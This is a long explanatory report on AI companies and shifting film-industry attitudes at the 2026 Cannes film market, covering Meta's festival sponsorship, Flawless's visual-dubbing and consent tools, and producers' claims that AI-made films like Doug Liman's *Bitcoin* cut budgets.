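# AI companies and changing attitudes to AI at the 2026 Cannes film market

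## The Cannes film market and the arrival of AI companies

The Marché du Film is the trade market that runs alongside the Cannes Film Festival on the French Riviera every May. Producers go there to raise money for films, and sales companies go there to sell the rights to them. In May 2026, many artificial intelligence companies were also on the seafront, including makers of voice software, video generators and production tools. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was there too, and had just become an official partner of the festival. Many people in the film business had objected to AI. AFP's *Cannes Festival signs up Meta as sponsor amid AI fears* (2026) notes that AI was central to the strikes that shut down Hollywood in 2023, and in February 2026 thousands of French actors and filmmakers signed an open letter accusing AI tools of "plundering" talent. The AI companies came to Cannes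 to argue that at least some of the technology could save money without stealing from anyone, and some producers were willing to listen.

### The festival and the market

The name "Cannes" covers two events, the film festival and the film market, and a company that boasts of having been there may mean either.

The public knows Cannes for its festival. Programmers select the films, which premiere before critics and guests, and juries award prizes. The 79th festival ran from 12 to 23 May 2026, with 22 films competing for the main prize, the Palme d'Or. The South Korean director Park Chan-wook presided over a nine-member jury that included the American actress Demi Moore and the director Chloé Zhao (Festival de Cannes, 2026). Jurors, directors and festival officials made some of the most widely repeated remarks about AI at their press conferences.

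The Cannes film market is a place of business with no jury, where companies have stands, private screenings and many meetings in hotel suites, and can show films that the festival's programmers did not choose. Guillaume Esmiol has run it alone since 2023, after a career in business development and digital innovation. In *Cannes Market Goes Beyond Film Sales With AI, Creator Economy Focus* (2026), he described it to Roxborough as three markets in one: one for selling films, one for developing and financing them, and one for knowledge, by which he meant panels and conferences. AI companies mostly entered through the conference programme, although the people they hoped to reach were there for the selling and financing.

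A producer who wants to make a $10 million thriller without a studio starts by putting together a package, which is a film offered for sale before it is finished, usually with a script, a director and some of the cast attached. A sales agent, a company that sells a film's rights to distributors territory by territory for a commission, sets an asking price for each country and pitches the package to buyers. If a German distributor likes the script and the lead actor, it may agree to a pre-sale, committing a fixed sum for the German rights before the film is made. It typically pays a small part on signature and the rest when the finished film arrives. The producer takes these contracts to a bank, which lends against them. If the bank lends $5 million and tax credits bring in another $2 million, she still has to raise $3 million from investors, who usually get their money back last, or the film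 won't be made.

Buyers of unmade films pay largely for well-known actors, because the cast is one of the few things they can judge in advance. Each dollar cut from the budget reduces the gap that investors have to fill, which is enough reason for a producer to watch a demonstration of software marketed as a way to cut shooting costs.

By most accounts, the 2026 market was decent. Buyers told Screen Daily, in *Cannes TPs 2026* (2026), that the packages were better than the year before but complained about prices, naming *The Housemaid 2*, which Lionsgate International was selling, and *John Doe*, a Jason Statham thriller from Black Bear. Finished films also sold. The American distributor A24 reportedly paid $17 million for worldwide rights to *Club Kid*, a hit in one of the festival's own sections. But Esmiol told Roxborough that cinema takings in some territories had not returned to pre-Covid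 levels, so some distributors found it harder to buy films or to pay what they once did.

The 2026 Cannes film market drew a record of about 16,000 registered participants from 140 countries, slightly more than in 2025, according to the market's own figures, reported in *Cannes Market Posts Record Attendance Against Complex Geopolitical Backdrop* (Goodfellow, 2026). They were among some 40,000 professionals expected at the festival as a whole. The participants included 1,700 buyers, and 600 companies were exhibiting. The programme had 250 industry events and 100 conference sessions, alongside 1,500 festival and market screenings. The United States, France and Britain sent the most people, and Japan, the guest of honour, sent nearly 50% more than the year before.

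Follows (2026), in *Nine takeaways from the 2026 Cannes Marché du Film*, accepted the record attendance of 16,000 but suspected that the market had drawn more spectators rather than become healthier. By his account, dealmakers now do most of their negotiating by email and video call, and come to Cannes to confirm in person deals they have mostly agreed already. Screen Daily found buyers and sellers at work from Saturday 9 May, three days before the official opening, and some had left by Saturday 16 May. AI and virtual-production people then filled the seafront, and the market held more than 20 technology sessions in its last four days. The audience at a packed AI panel on 18 May may therefore have included few film buyers.

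### "AI for Talent"

Cannes Next, the market's programme for new technology, has been based since 2025 in Village Innovation, a space of just over 1,000 square metres by the old port. According to the Marché du Film's *Village Innovation*, half of the space is a pavilion for talks and demonstrations, and a terrace overlooking the harbour is used for networking. Nine companies exhibited there in 2026, including the voice-cloning company Respeecher. Deadline (2025) linked Respeecher to two prestige films, Jacques Audiard's *Emilia Pérez* and *The Brutalist*, where its software was used on the Hungarian dialogue but not the English.

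The largest object in the Village was a virtual production stage. In virtual production, actors perform in front of a wall of LED screens showing a background that shifts with the camera, so the crew films actor and setting together instead of adding the setting months later. Marché du Film (2026) announced in April that the stage would be the biggest ever seen at a film market. ROE Visual (2026), the screen manufacturer the pavilion was named after, described a working showcase where cinematographers and studio heads could try the equipment. Virtual production does not require AI, since artists can build the backgrounds by hand, but film crews are starting to use the two technologies together, and the market promoted them side by side.

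The centrepiece for AI was the AI for Talent Summit, now in its second year, on the mornings of 15 and 16 May at a beach venue on the Croisette, the seafront boulevard. The announced themes were the use of AI in production workflows, its ethical and responsible use, and education. Esmiol's headline session put James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google and its parent Alphabet, on stage with Darren Aronofsky, the director of *Black Swan*, whose studio Primordial Soup makes short films with generative tools. Other sessions drew on the director Xavier Gens and on Guillaume Duchemin of La Fémis, the French film school. The newsletter AIography (2026) also listed:

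- Chad Nelson of OpenAI
- Josh DiCarlo of the video-generation company Luma AI
- Alex George of the voice company ElevenLabs
- Margarita Grubina of Respeecher
- Bonnie Rosen of Disney's start-up accelerator
- Scott Mann, co-founder of Flawless, a company that alters filmed performances

Esmiol chose the name "AI for Talent Summit", rather than simply "AI summit", to frame the discussion. He told Roxborough that the market wanted to talk about technology that enhances creativity and opens up new business, not about "AI replacing creativity". If people in the industry have fears, he said, the market should explain the technology and address them, preferably with examples from actual films. He added that when he talked to people using these tools, he found that their projects involved a lot of humans.

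That framing takes a side in a dispute, because many actors, directors and writers, whom the film trade calls "talent", question whether AI works for them or instead of them. Despite its name, the Marché du Film's *AI for Talent Summit* restricted requests for a place to top executives, investors, senior technologists and selected journalists, and AIography's list of speakers includes no actors. Esmiol did allow for disagreement. He promised a session that would try to define "responsible AI", since not everybody has the same definition, and a platform for start-ups with new ways of defending authors' rights. He was also open about not knowing how things would turn out, recalling a start-up that wanted to be "the Pixar of the AI era" and saying that someone might manage it, "or maybe not".

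### Meta's partnership with the festival

Meta, the most visible technology company in Cannes, had a deal with the festival rather than the market. On 11 May, the day before the opening, Meta (2026) announced that it had become an official partner in a "multi-year strategic partnership". It replaced the video platform TikTok. Neither Meta nor the festival gave the deal's price or exact length in public statements.

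Meta set up in the Majestic, one of the grand hotels on the Croisette, from 12 to 19 May. Much of what it showed was consumer electronics. Guests could try the company's Ray-Ban camera glasses, use them to film their walk along a mock red carpet, and see the Palme d'Or, which was on display in Meta's rooms throughout the festival. The AI on offer included live translation through the glasses and a tool that dubs short videos on Facebook and Instagram into nine languages and adjusts the speaker's lips to match. Meta was also the technology partner on *John Lennon: The Last Interview*, a Steven Soderbergh documentary in the festival's official selection.

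AFP reported the deal alongside concerns about the glasses' effect on privacy and the video generators' effect on jobs, copyright and original storytelling. *Cannes 2026* (2026), from the Italian magazine nss, contrasted the partnership with a speech of 9 April in which the festival's president, Iris Knobloch, said of AI that "we refuse to let it dictate its law to cinema". The magazine also accused Meta of using the glamour of Cannes to cover a poor legal record, citing a Los Angeles court that had held the company liable for designing addictive products for minors. It presented a protest by 4,000 French actors as part of a wave of anger at the choice of Meta, but AFP dated their open letter to February, three months before Meta announced the deal, and the signatories were objecting to generative AI in general.

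The festival's position was awkward. On the day of Meta's announcement, its director, Thierry Frémaux, told reporters that Cannes stood with artists, screenwriters and voice actors. He suggested that films might one day carry a label saying they were made without AI, like the organic label on food. *Cannes Film Festival opens, grappling with AI and Hollywood* (Prothom Alo, 2026) contrasted the two pieces of news with the word "nonetheless". Asked whether the partnership would end the festival's ban on red-carpet selfies, Frémaux said no, and NDTV reported that he insisted sponsorship and artistic decisions were separate. Neither AFP nor nss magazine suggested that the sponsorship had won Soderbergh's film its place, but the festival will keep facing the question because it is showing a film made partly with its sponsor's software.

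### Assistive and generative AI

People at Cannes divided AI products into two categories, generative and assistive. *Generative AI* produces new images, video, sound or text, usually from a written instruction, after training on very large collections of existing material. *Assistive AI* is the industry's term for software that alters existing footage or helps with routine work. TheWrap's *AI Surprise in Cannes* (2026) gives as examples dubbing into foreign languages, matching the picture to dubbed or rewritten lines, and back-office production tasks. The article describes assistive tools as posing no particular threat to copyright or creative work, and generative AI as the threat. Many vendors would agree, though the boundary between the two categories is disputed.

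### What else was on show

Flawless, which calls its products "assistive", launched an AI platform on 15 May that it described as "rights-first" (Flawless, 2026). NewHollywood.com, another assistive AI company, gathered about 100 people on a yacht to hear from filmmakers already using AI. Its founder, Alan Pao, told TheWrap that the company was working with studios including Disney on storyboards, accounting and scheduling. ACME AI, a venture led by the producer Ryan Kavanaugh, supplied the technology for *Bitcoin*, a $70 million film by Doug Liman whose sellers were meeting buyers at the Majestic.

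The companies behind video generators made the larger claims. The company behind Kling AI, a Chinese video model, held a panel at the market about three productions. The following account relies on the company's own description (Kling AI, 2026), so its praise should be treated with caution.

- *House of David*, an American biblical series, had 72 shots involving AI in its first season and more than four times as many in its second. Kling also stated that its model had generated "the vast majority of its production shots", which makes sense only if it means the AI shots.
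- *Raphael*, from Mateo AI Studio, is South Korea's first full-length feature made entirely with generative AI, or will be, since it was still in production.
- *Born of the Tide* is a Chinese epic about the Tanka, a people who traditionally live on boats. Kling called it the first AI-generated epic on that subject, a title for which competition must be thin.

At the same panel, Kling announced a partnership with the British company Evolutionary Films on *Minibots*, an animated feature. The film's producers have adopted a charter under which human actors create and own all the performances, and Kling included this promise in its publicity.

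*Hell Grind* is a 95-minute action fantasy about four thieves who open a portal to the underworld. Higgsfield, an AI video platform in San Francisco, presents it as the first feature produced entirely with its software. Screen Daily reported that Higgsfield unveiled a teaser at a private industry event on 16 May and planned a full screening at a local cinema, the Olympia, on 21 May. The screening was a side event and not part of the Cannes Film Festival, as Creative Bloq pointed out in *The future is one person making a whole film*, but headlines announced that a wholly AI-generated film had premiered at the festival. Creative Bloq also wrote that a team of 15 in Kazakhstan had "purportedly" made the film in 14 days.

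*Critterz* took the conventional route, with a sales company offering it to distributors. Televisual reported that the Hollywood independent AGC Studios was to launch worldwide sales at the market. It also reported that the project began among people connected to OpenAI, and that the AI entertainment company amersia first built its production system, Woven, to make it. Broadcast, in *Amersia will provide tools for filmmakers*, described Woven as a shared workspace for making AI-generated video. James Richardson and Allan Niblo, the founders of the British producer Vertigo Films, set up amersia, and Vertigo's majority owner, the larger group Federation Studios, is a founding partner.

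There was less AI on the festival's own screens. TheWrap wrote that AI had not yet appeared in any film in competition or elsewhere in the festival, but it overlooked Soderbergh's documentary and the Immersive Competition, the festival's contest for virtual reality and installations. AIography counted five AI works in that contest, including a reimagining of the 1982 film *Koyaanisqatsi* and an installation set in a self-driving taxi. Judging by their descriptions, some of the five may be about AI as much as made with it.

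TheWrap reported that some film professionals had moved from panic and hostility to curiosity about what AI could do for their budgets. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) found the tone softening "in many quarters". But The Hollywood Reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *AI 'Crashes the Party' at This Year's Cannes Film Festival*, called the new mood "uneasy acceptance".

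## The case made by Flawless

Flawless had a pitch for people who dislike AI. Scott Mann, a British director of thrillers who co-founded the company, promoted its software on the beach at Cannes while wearing a pin that read "Fuck AI". He told TheWrap that film people should unite behind the right kind of AI and fight the wrong kind. By the wrong kind, which is presumably what the pin referred to, Mann means generative models trained on other people's work without a licence. Outside a Flawless party at a beach club, he told the Associated Press that unlicensed generative AI was bad, but that the film industry "needs saving" and the right technology could help, Newsday reported.

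### The argument

Flawless objects to generative AI mainly because of how developers train it. An actor agrees to appear in a particular film, and a studio pays to make it. If an AI company then trains a model on that film, the model can generate new footage that draws on the actor's performance and the studio's investment, though neither agreed to this. Amit Kapur, a technology executive who became Flawless's co-chief executive alongside Mann in 2026, calls this theft in *Flawless Is Doing AI Filmmaking Right. That’s Why I Said Yes* (2026).

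Flawless also makes a commercial argument to studios. According to its *Our Mission*, generative tools produce material that nobody can copyright. That would be a serious problem at a film market, because a distributor won't pay much for exclusive rights to something anyone may copy. Many lawyers would qualify the claim, since a film made mostly by people can have copyright even if some of its shots don't. Flawless argues that its own tools avoid the problem because they start from an actor's real performance and the actor approves the changes.

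Mann argues that refusing all AI won't stop the harmful kind. "We can't put our heads in the sand, we'll get wiped out," he told TheWrap. He complained to the Associated Press that people use "AI" as a catch-all term. An editor who hates deepfakes may refuse to fix a line of dialogue with licensed software, but that won't stop anyone from making deepfakes. If producers are short of money and the only cheap tools are unlicensed, some will use them.

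Resistance has achieved more than this suggests. In their 2023 strike, American screen actors won a requirement that studios get their consent for many digital alterations. Flawless announced its consent software, the Artistic Rights Treasury (A.R.T.), a month into the strike, and its company history links the two. Mann could reply that the actors were demanding limits on AI, which is roughly what he recommends, rather than a ban.

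The last part of the argument is economic. Kapur describes an industry with fewer productions and tighter budgets, and says assistive AI could change "the economics of the whole thing". Mann told the BBC's *Will AI make language dubbing easy for film and TV?* that his technology costs about a tenth as much as reshooting a scene or changing it any other way. If a reshoot to change a few lines would cost $200,000, the software would cost $20,000 by Mann's figure. The $180,000 saved would cover only 6% of a $3 million gap in a film's financing.

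Reaching new audiences could matter more. Maxime Cottray, chief operating officer of the Los Angeles company XYZ Films, told the BBC that foreign-language films in the United States had been limited to art-house audiences. If Americans would watch a Swedish film that appeared to be in English, its producer might sell the American rights for a worthwhile sum. Kapur predicts a renaissance in global filmmaking.

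Flawless has an obvious commercial interest in all this, since it sells both the assistive tools and the consent software that goes with them.

### From *Heist* to *Watch the Skies*

Mann directed *Heist*, a crime thriller with Robert De Niro, in 2014. TNW's *Inside the AI startup refining Hollywood* (2025) reports that he said he was "horrified" when he saw it dubbed into another language. Translators usually rewrite dialogue to fit the mouth movements on screen, and voice actors then stretch or hurry their delivery to match. Freethink's *AI dubbing can make actors appear to speak any language* repeats Mann's earlier explanation to Wired that a small change to a word or a performance can have a large effect on a character, and so on the film.

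Mann tried scanning actors' heads, but the results didn't look real. He then found *Deep Video Portraits*, a 2018 research paper on a method for re-animating a person's head from a single video. He and the researchers tested the method by making De Niro's character speak German. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Hollywood Discovers Saarbrücken-Based Research for the Film Industry* confirms that Christian Theobalt, a director at the German institute, met Mann at the conference where the paper appeared and has worked closely with the company from the start. Two of Flawless's lead scientists are Theobalt's former doctoral students.

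Mann founded Flawless with Nick Lynes, a technology entrepreneur, in 2019. The company and IBC (2025) both give that year, but TNW gives 2018 and the BBC gives 2020. The company's timeline is also inconsistent, since it has Mann discovering the research in 2018 but not seeing the dub that sent him looking for it until 2019.

Flawless's first product, TrueSync, performs visual dubbing, which changes actors' mouth movements on screen to match dialogue in another language. But the company became known for a film that used the technology to remove swearing. Mann's thriller *Fall* (2022) had too many profanities for a PG-13, the American rating that lets children in without an adult. The actors recorded milder words, and the software altered their mouths to match. IBC reports 30 replacements, while TNW reports 36 offending words, of which Mann kept one, the number he understood the ratings board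 to allow.

*Fall* got its PG-13 rating and earned a reported $21 million on a budget of $3 million. Nobody can say how much it would have earned with the swearing left in. Removing the swearing also brought Flawless into contact with the actors' union before most people had heard of generative AI. Mann says that the distributor, Lionsgate, was ready to pull the release unless the union was satisfied, and that the union "gave it the thumbs up".

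Flawless put a broader tool, DeepEditor, on sale in February 2025. Editors can use it to change a line, insert a pause or move an actor's better delivery from one take to another. They can try an edit in draft before paying for a final version, at a price that depends partly on where the film will be shown. Flawless' *DeepEditor* gives the example of *Playdate*, in which replacing five lines of profanity brought the rating down from R to PG-13. Jason Benoit, one of the film's producers, says the change widened its audience to families.

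The company's best evidence that visual dubbing can open a new market is *Watch the Skies*, a Swedish science-fiction film about a teenager looking for her missing father. An English version opened in 110 AMC cinemas in the United States in May 2025. Flawless calls it the first visually dubbed feature released in cinemas. Cottray told the BBC that the film would never have reached American cinemas without the English dub. He isn't neutral, because XYZ Films and Flawless had acquired the film together, and the BBC gave no box-office figures. The release shows that a large cinema chain would take a visually dubbed film, and AMC took another that Halloween, the French horror film *Vincent Must Die*. JoBlo's *Hallow Road and Vincent Must Die double feature coming to AMC theatres* described it as the company's second English-language release of the year.

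Neta Alexander, who teaches film and media at Yale, doubts that visual dubbing is good for international cinema. She told the BBC that making foreign films look and sound English could leave audiences with a "sanitised" idea of other cultures and weaken support for subtitles, which deaf viewers and language learners rely on. Mann thinks many English speakers never see these films because they dislike both subtitles and ordinary dubbing. Both may be right, since a visually dubbed film could find new viewers and also make the original harder to see in a cinema.

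### The Cannes announcement

Until May 2026, Flawless sold a few tools of its own. The platform it announced on 15 May is supposed to also include other companies' tools for voices, translation and other production work, with A.R.T. handling permissions for all of them. A studio making an English version of a Korean film might then use one company's voice software and Flawless's visual dubbing without setting up a separate consent system for each. Flawless wrote that the platform "will integrate" these technologies, so much of this was still to come.

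Flawless named Google DeepMind, Respeecher and the AI dubbing company Dubformer as early participants. Buzz Hays, who leads Google's work with the entertainment industry, praised Flawless's "thoughtful framework".

Google DeepMind is an awkward partner for a company that objects to generative AI, because it makes Veo, one of the best-known video generators. Flawless didn't say which of DeepMind's tools it would use or what their developers had trained them on. A generative model trained on licensed footage would meet Mann's objection, and Flawless might instead use DeepMind software that doesn't generate video. But if a participant's model was trained on unlicensed films, an actor's approval of the finished shot does nothing for the people whose work was used in training, and using their work would still be theft by Kapur's own definition.

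The most valuable endorsement came from Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the chief negotiator of SAG-AFTRA, the main union of American screen actors. He said he had been sceptical at first, having met "well over a hundred AI companies" with his team, but that Flawless had consistently lived up to its principles. The quotation appeared in the company's own press release, but Screen Daily had reported his praise for TrueSync more than a year earlier. His opinion matters because he represents the people whose faces the software alters. Flawless is also a useful example for him, because studios will find it harder to argue that asking actors for permission is impractical if one company can do it.

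Flawless said it had built the platform with Hollywood guilds and major studios, but did not name any of the studios. TheWrap said of the plan in its festival newsletter, "Hey, it's worth a shot", and pointed out that the collaborators "remain unnamed".

### What outsiders can confirm

Sources outside the company support several of its claims. News outlets reported the changes to *Fall* and the American release of *Watch the Skies*, a research institute vouches for the science, and the union's support is public. The awards are also real recognition, though some carry more weight than others. *Time* magazine listed TrueSync among the best inventions of 2021. In 2026 the company won a Lumiere Award from the Advanced Imaging Society, a group of entertainment technologists that, according to Kapur, had invited Flawless to join. Kapur also says that he and his colleagues got the phrase "assistive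 AI" from someone at a conference with the society, which seems at odds with the company's claim to have pioneered the field.

The size of the business is much harder to check. Flawless says major studios have used its tools on "hundreds" of productions, but it has publicly identified only a handful. TNW adds the Marvel blockbuster *Venom: The Last Dance*. The company's count of altered shots has also fallen, from "tens of thousands" in February (Flawless, 2026) to "thousands" in May. Careless publicity is a more likely explanation than a shrinking business, but neither number is much use as evidence.

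Flawless's product page lists Disney, Warner Bros., Netflix, Sony Pictures and other well-known companies as customers. Big studios have therefore probably paid for the software at some point, but the list doesn't show that they use it widely. Flawless also claims on the page to be trusted by "every major studio and streamer", though it doesn't list Universal or Paramount.

Mann explains the gap between the hundreds of productions and the few named films by saying that many people are reluctant to admit they use AI tools, as he told TheWrap. TNW also found that some clients preferred not to advertise the results. This explanation is plausible, given how angry many actors and filmmakers are about AI. But the clients' reluctance also means that outsiders cannot verify the total, which is uncomfortable for a company that promises transparency.

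### Since May

Little has been made public about the platform since Cannes. In September 2026, the newest item on Flawless' *Press* page was still the announcement of 15 May. Flawless had not announced a production made with the platform or reported that the three outside companies' tools were working. Studios may be using the platform quietly, as they seem to have used the earlier tools.

In the same announcement, Flawless promised visually dubbed versions of three more films "in the coming year": *Tatami*, a drama about an Iranian judo fighter; *The Light*, by the German director Tom Tykwer; and *Smugglers*, a South Korean crime film. None of them appears to have come out yet. Flawless has until May 2027 to keep its promise, but the projects were not new. The companies behind the English version of *Smugglers* had planned to release it in 2024. In early 2025, Screen Daily listed all three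 films, along with *Watch the Skies* and *Vincent Must Die*, in a group of films, some of which were due to open in the United States that year. Of that group, only *Watch the Skies* and *Vincent Must Die* did so in visually dubbed form.

*Tatami* may now be harder to sell, because Rotten Tomatoes shows that American critics were already reviewing it in June 2025. A visually dubbed version would have to attract people who had passed up the film the first time. *The Book of Solutions* appeared in a 2025 Variety headline about forthcoming films using the process, but Flawless left it out of the list it gave at Cannes. The delays suggest that visual dubbing has not yet made foreign films easy to sell in America, but they could have many causes, including trouble finding distributors, and they don't show that the technology has failed.

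Visual dubbing is spreading. In September, Amazon's Prime Video began offering a version of its German series *Maxton Hall* in which the actors' lips match the English dub, according to TechSpot's *Amazon's Prime Video is using AI to make dubbed actors' mouths match* (2026). Human actors recorded the English voices, as Flawless recommends. Amazon plans to extend the feature to other titles. Flawless displays Prime Video among its customers, and *Watch the Skies* has been streaming there since October 2025. Amazon didn't say whose AI it used on *Maxton Hall*, though, and if it built its own system, it is a very large competitor to Flawless.

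## The case made by producers and dealmakers

Most producers at Cannes were trying to finance films, not sell AI tools. Financing was so difficult in 2026 that almost any promise of lower costs was worth hearing.

### Why a small saving matters

According to Follows, pre-sales have weakened, and private investors now cover some of the funding that distributors used to provide. The market runs a programme for these investors, the Investors Circle, which presented eight film projects in its fourth edition, according to Marché du Film's *Cannes Investors Circle Celebrates a Successful Fourth Edition* (2026). Because investors are repaid last, they have more reason than distributors to ask what a film costs.

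Even a very strong package leaves producers with a lot of money to raise. *The Brigands of Rattlecreek* is a western by Park Chan-wook, the president of the festival jury, with Matthew McConaughey, Austin Butler and Pedro Pascal. Clockwork, a new Warner Bros. label, was negotiating for the North American rights at $15 million, according to Dark Horizons' *Warners Clockwork In Talks For “Rattlecreek”*. The deal would cover a quarter of the film's $60 million budget.

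Screen Daily reported that Lionsgate International was asking buyers in many territories for up to five times as much for *The Housemaid 2* as it had for the original. Spencer Pollard, who runs the British company Kaleidoscope Film Distribution, said that distributors were struggling to resell films to streaming services and pay television. Buyers from the Middle East, Ukraine and Russia found the prices especially hard to meet, and people began to speculate about whether AI would lower production budgets.

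A lower budget helps when buyers are unsure about a film, because the seller can accept a smaller offer and still pay for the production. It wouldn't have helped much with *The Housemaid 2*. The first film took $399 million worldwide, and Lionsgate could raise its price for the sequel because distributors wanted it regardless of its budget.

The market had plenty of films of both kinds. Olivier Mortagne of the Benelux distributor Paradiso told Screen Daily that the market was "very healthy", and sellers reported good demand for thrillers, action and horror. Follows kept hearing the word "strategic", which he took to mean that people were being cautious, making fewer films and packaging them more carefully. Roeg Sutherland, who co-heads film finance at the talent agency CAA, saw opportunities in the disruption, including the chance "to make movies for the right price".

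Even a fairly small saving could matter to the producer of the $10 million thriller, who was $3 million short after her bank loan and tax credits. Suppose AI cuts the cost by a fifth, to $8 million. The bank still lends $5 million, but tax credits, which usually repay a share of what a production spends, fall from $2 million to $1.6 million. She now needs $1.4 million from investors, less than half the original $3 million.

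The calculation works only if distributors pay as much for the cheaper film. If they worry that it will look low-budget or that audiences will avoid it, the bank may lend her only $3.4 million against their contracts. She would then need $3 million, the same as before.

### Jon Erwin's claim

Jon Erwin, who made *House of David* for Amazon, gave the most impressive figures. He has since finished *The Old Stories: Moses*, another biblical series for Amazon, starring Ben Kingsley. TheWrap met him at the NewHollywood.com yacht party and reported, evidently on his word, that the series had taken half the time and budget. Erwin said the first episode took three months instead of six, and the shoot took only a week. He added, "It's the only way to bring jobs back to LA."

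A biblical epic is a favourable case for the technology because ancient cities and large crowds are expensive to film and fairly easy to add behind an actor. A drama set in a kitchen has little scenery to save on. Erwin is also an enthusiast who gives tutorials on software he has developed. He gave TheWrap no dollar budget for the series or for the conventional version he compared it with, so readers cannot check the "half" figure.

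*Moses* also had a streaming company behind it, so it is weak evidence of how an independent producer would fare with pre-sales. If Amazon pays for a series that costs half as much to make, whether Amazon or the producer keeps the savings depends on the contract. Erwin has stuck with the method. In July he defended the use of AI in his film *Young Washington*, saying it had made the production "safe" and "affordable" (D'Silva, 2026, *Young Washington's Controversial AI Use Explained by Director*).

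### How Doug Liman made *Bitcoin*

Other producers at Cannes wanted to see *Bitcoin* more than any other production. Casey Affleck plays Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist who says he invented bitcoin under the name Satoshi Nakamoto, though a British judge ruled in 2024 that he was not Nakamoto. Gal Gadot plays a reporter investigating him, and Pete Davidson plays Calvin Ayre, a gambling entrepreneur who supports him.

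The producer Ryan Kavanaugh commissioned the script and then took it to Liman, the director of *The Bourne Identity*. The script had about 200 locations, including Antarctica, Antigua and Las Vegas. Kavanaugh said that he and his colleagues estimated that filming it conventionally would cost more than $300 million, and decided "very early on" to use AI. They also founded a company, Acme AI & FX, to do the work. TheWrap's *Inside Doug Liman's $70 Million AI-Made Movie* describes what came next.

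The production designer, Oliver Scholl, started in October 2025 with drawings, renderings and 3D models, much as he would have on any film. His team fed these images into an AI system, which generated versions of the sets. The cinematographer, Henry Braham, then used the system to light each scene before it was filmed.

The 20-day shoot took place in a former car showroom in West London. The producers lit the room evenly and covered the walls in grey because the usual blue and green screens had given poorer results in tests. The cast wore real costumes and climbed on real stairs and platforms, but almost everything else would be added later. Affleck compared it to acting in a Broadway play.

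The producers said that AI would not alter the performances, but Tangermann (2026) reports in *Gal Godot Starring in Heavily AI-Generated Movie About the Glories of Bitcoin* that an earlier British casting notice had warned it might "adjust" some of them. The article also reports that Gadot's lawyers spent six months reviewing what the AI might do. In *Gal Gadot Defends Starring in AI Movie With Casey Affleck*, Loving (2026) quotes an interview in which Gadot said she "absolutely did not want the AI to have anything to do with" her performance. TheWrap described the film as both "fully-generated" and containing the actors' real footage, an apparent contradiction that is part of the wider dispute over what counts as generative.

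Liman explained the editing at a Google developer conference in May, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). AI artists in the editing room made still images of the settings. The editors used these in an animatic, a rough draft of the film, so that Liman could judge a scene before paying for finished images. When a scene didn't work, the team rewrote it and shot it again. The producers planned 30 weeks of post-production, with 55 AI artists.

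When Liman took on the film, he estimated that post-production would take 40 years. About two months before his May talk, around the end of the shoot, the estimate was still three years. It then fell to six months, a drop PPC Land attributes to new Google models. Liman had bet that the tools would improve in time, and they did. Few independent producers could take that risk, because a bank that lends against pre-sales wants to know when the film will be finished.

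### Selling *Bitcoin*

The sales company 193, which also took on Steven Soderbergh's Lennon documentary, offered *Bitcoin* to distributors at Cannes. Liman showed a ten-minute preview and said the response was strong. Screen Daily reported that Sun Distribution had bought the rights for Latin America, Spain and South Africa. On 22 May, near the end of the festival, 193 announced several territory sales in a press release that Screen Daily thought it had timed to help close other deals.

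*Bitcoin* was harder to sell in the United States. It had no American distributor on 22 May, and the film site World of Reel wondered which studio would be willing to take it. One sentence in Screen Daily could mean that Clockwork was negotiating for *Bitcoin* as well as the western *Rattlecreek*, but Dark Horizons mentioned only *Rattlecreek*. No American company appears to have announced a deal for *Bitcoin* since. On 31 August Loving still described the film as forthcoming. Liman's estimate in May implied delivery in late November, but the film does not appear to have opened.

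Nobody can yet say whether audiences like the film, but many people hate the idea of it. In April, after TheWrap's visit to the set, one person online called it "Slop: The Movie". Gadot drew a lot of mockery, Tangermann reported, when she said on a podcast in August that "the train has left the station" on AI.

The financing is also unusual because Ayre, whom Davidson plays, is reportedly providing a significant portion of it. He was already backing the real Wright's work on digital-currency patents in 2017, according to people close to Wright cited in Fortune's *Man Claiming to Have Created Bitcoin Now Working With a Gambling Tycoon* (2017). A financier with a personal connection to the story may have reasons besides profit to fund the film. The $70 million is therefore weak evidence that AI makes a film attractive to ordinary investors. The foreign sales are better evidence, since Sun has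 to earn its money back from audiences.

### How much did AI save?

If *Bitcoin* cost $70 million with AI and would have cost $300 million without it, AI saved $230 million, or 77%. The $70 million is the reported cost of a film that Liman has shot, but the $300 million is an estimate for a conventional version that nobody had agreed to fund and that Kavanaugh called "obviously unproducible".

Many people found the estimate hard to believe. No Film School's *Doug Liman Just Shot a $70M AI Thriller in a Gray Box* pointed out that budgets of that size are for superhero films and *Avatar* sequels, and asked whether *Bitcoin* was a demonstration to sell Acme's services. TheWrap's *Doug Liman’s AI Film Hit a Nerve in Hollywood* compared the estimate with the $180 million cost of *Jurassic World: Rebirth*, a dinosaur film. Reported estimates also vary, with World of Reel giving a range of $200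 million to $300 million.

The percentage depends heavily on which figure one starts from:

| Cost without AI | Saving at a budget of $70 million | Share saved |
|---|---:|---:|
| $300 million (Kavanaugh's figure) | $230 million | 77% |
| $200 million (the low end in World of Reel) | $130 million | 65% |
| $180 million (the cost of *Jurassic World: Rebirth*) | $110 million | 61% |
| $100 million (hypothetical) | $30 million | 30% |

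The figure in the last row is invented, but it may be closest to the choice a financier would have faced. Without AI, Liman would have cut the script rather than send a crew to Antarctica. He described the usual negotiation, in which a director asks for Las Vegas, the producer offers a conference room in the basement of a London hotel, and they compromise. A conventional film on this scale might use 40 locations, according to PPC Land, while Liman used 150 cities. His line producer, who manages the budget, wanted 70 actors, but Liman insisted on at least 125.

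Liman also said that removing the limits on location had changed how the script was written. If so, the $300 million partly reflects the expense of conventionally filming a story that was shaped by AI. Compared with a cheaper version set in 40 places, *Bitcoin* may have saved a modest amount of money and gained many more locations. A buyer may well offer more for a thriller that appears to cross the world than for one set in hotel basements, but a higher sale price would not show that AI had cut costs by 77%.

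Kavanaugh declined to break down the $70 million. TheWrap presumed that a large part went to Liman and the stars, which would limit how much any producer could save by the same method, because generating Antigua with AI does not reduce actors' fees. *Bitcoin* also cost $10 million more than the planned budget of *Rattlecreek*, so even with AI it was not a cheap film by the standards of this market.

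Kavanaugh says Acme's technology saved a fortune on his production, but he also co-founded Acme and would like other producers to buy the technology. The company has ten more projects planned, studios in Los Angeles and London, and a third under construction in New York. A studio could check the savings by having an independent line producer cost the same script with Acme's technology and with conventional production, with permission to rewrite the conventional version as any sensible producer would.

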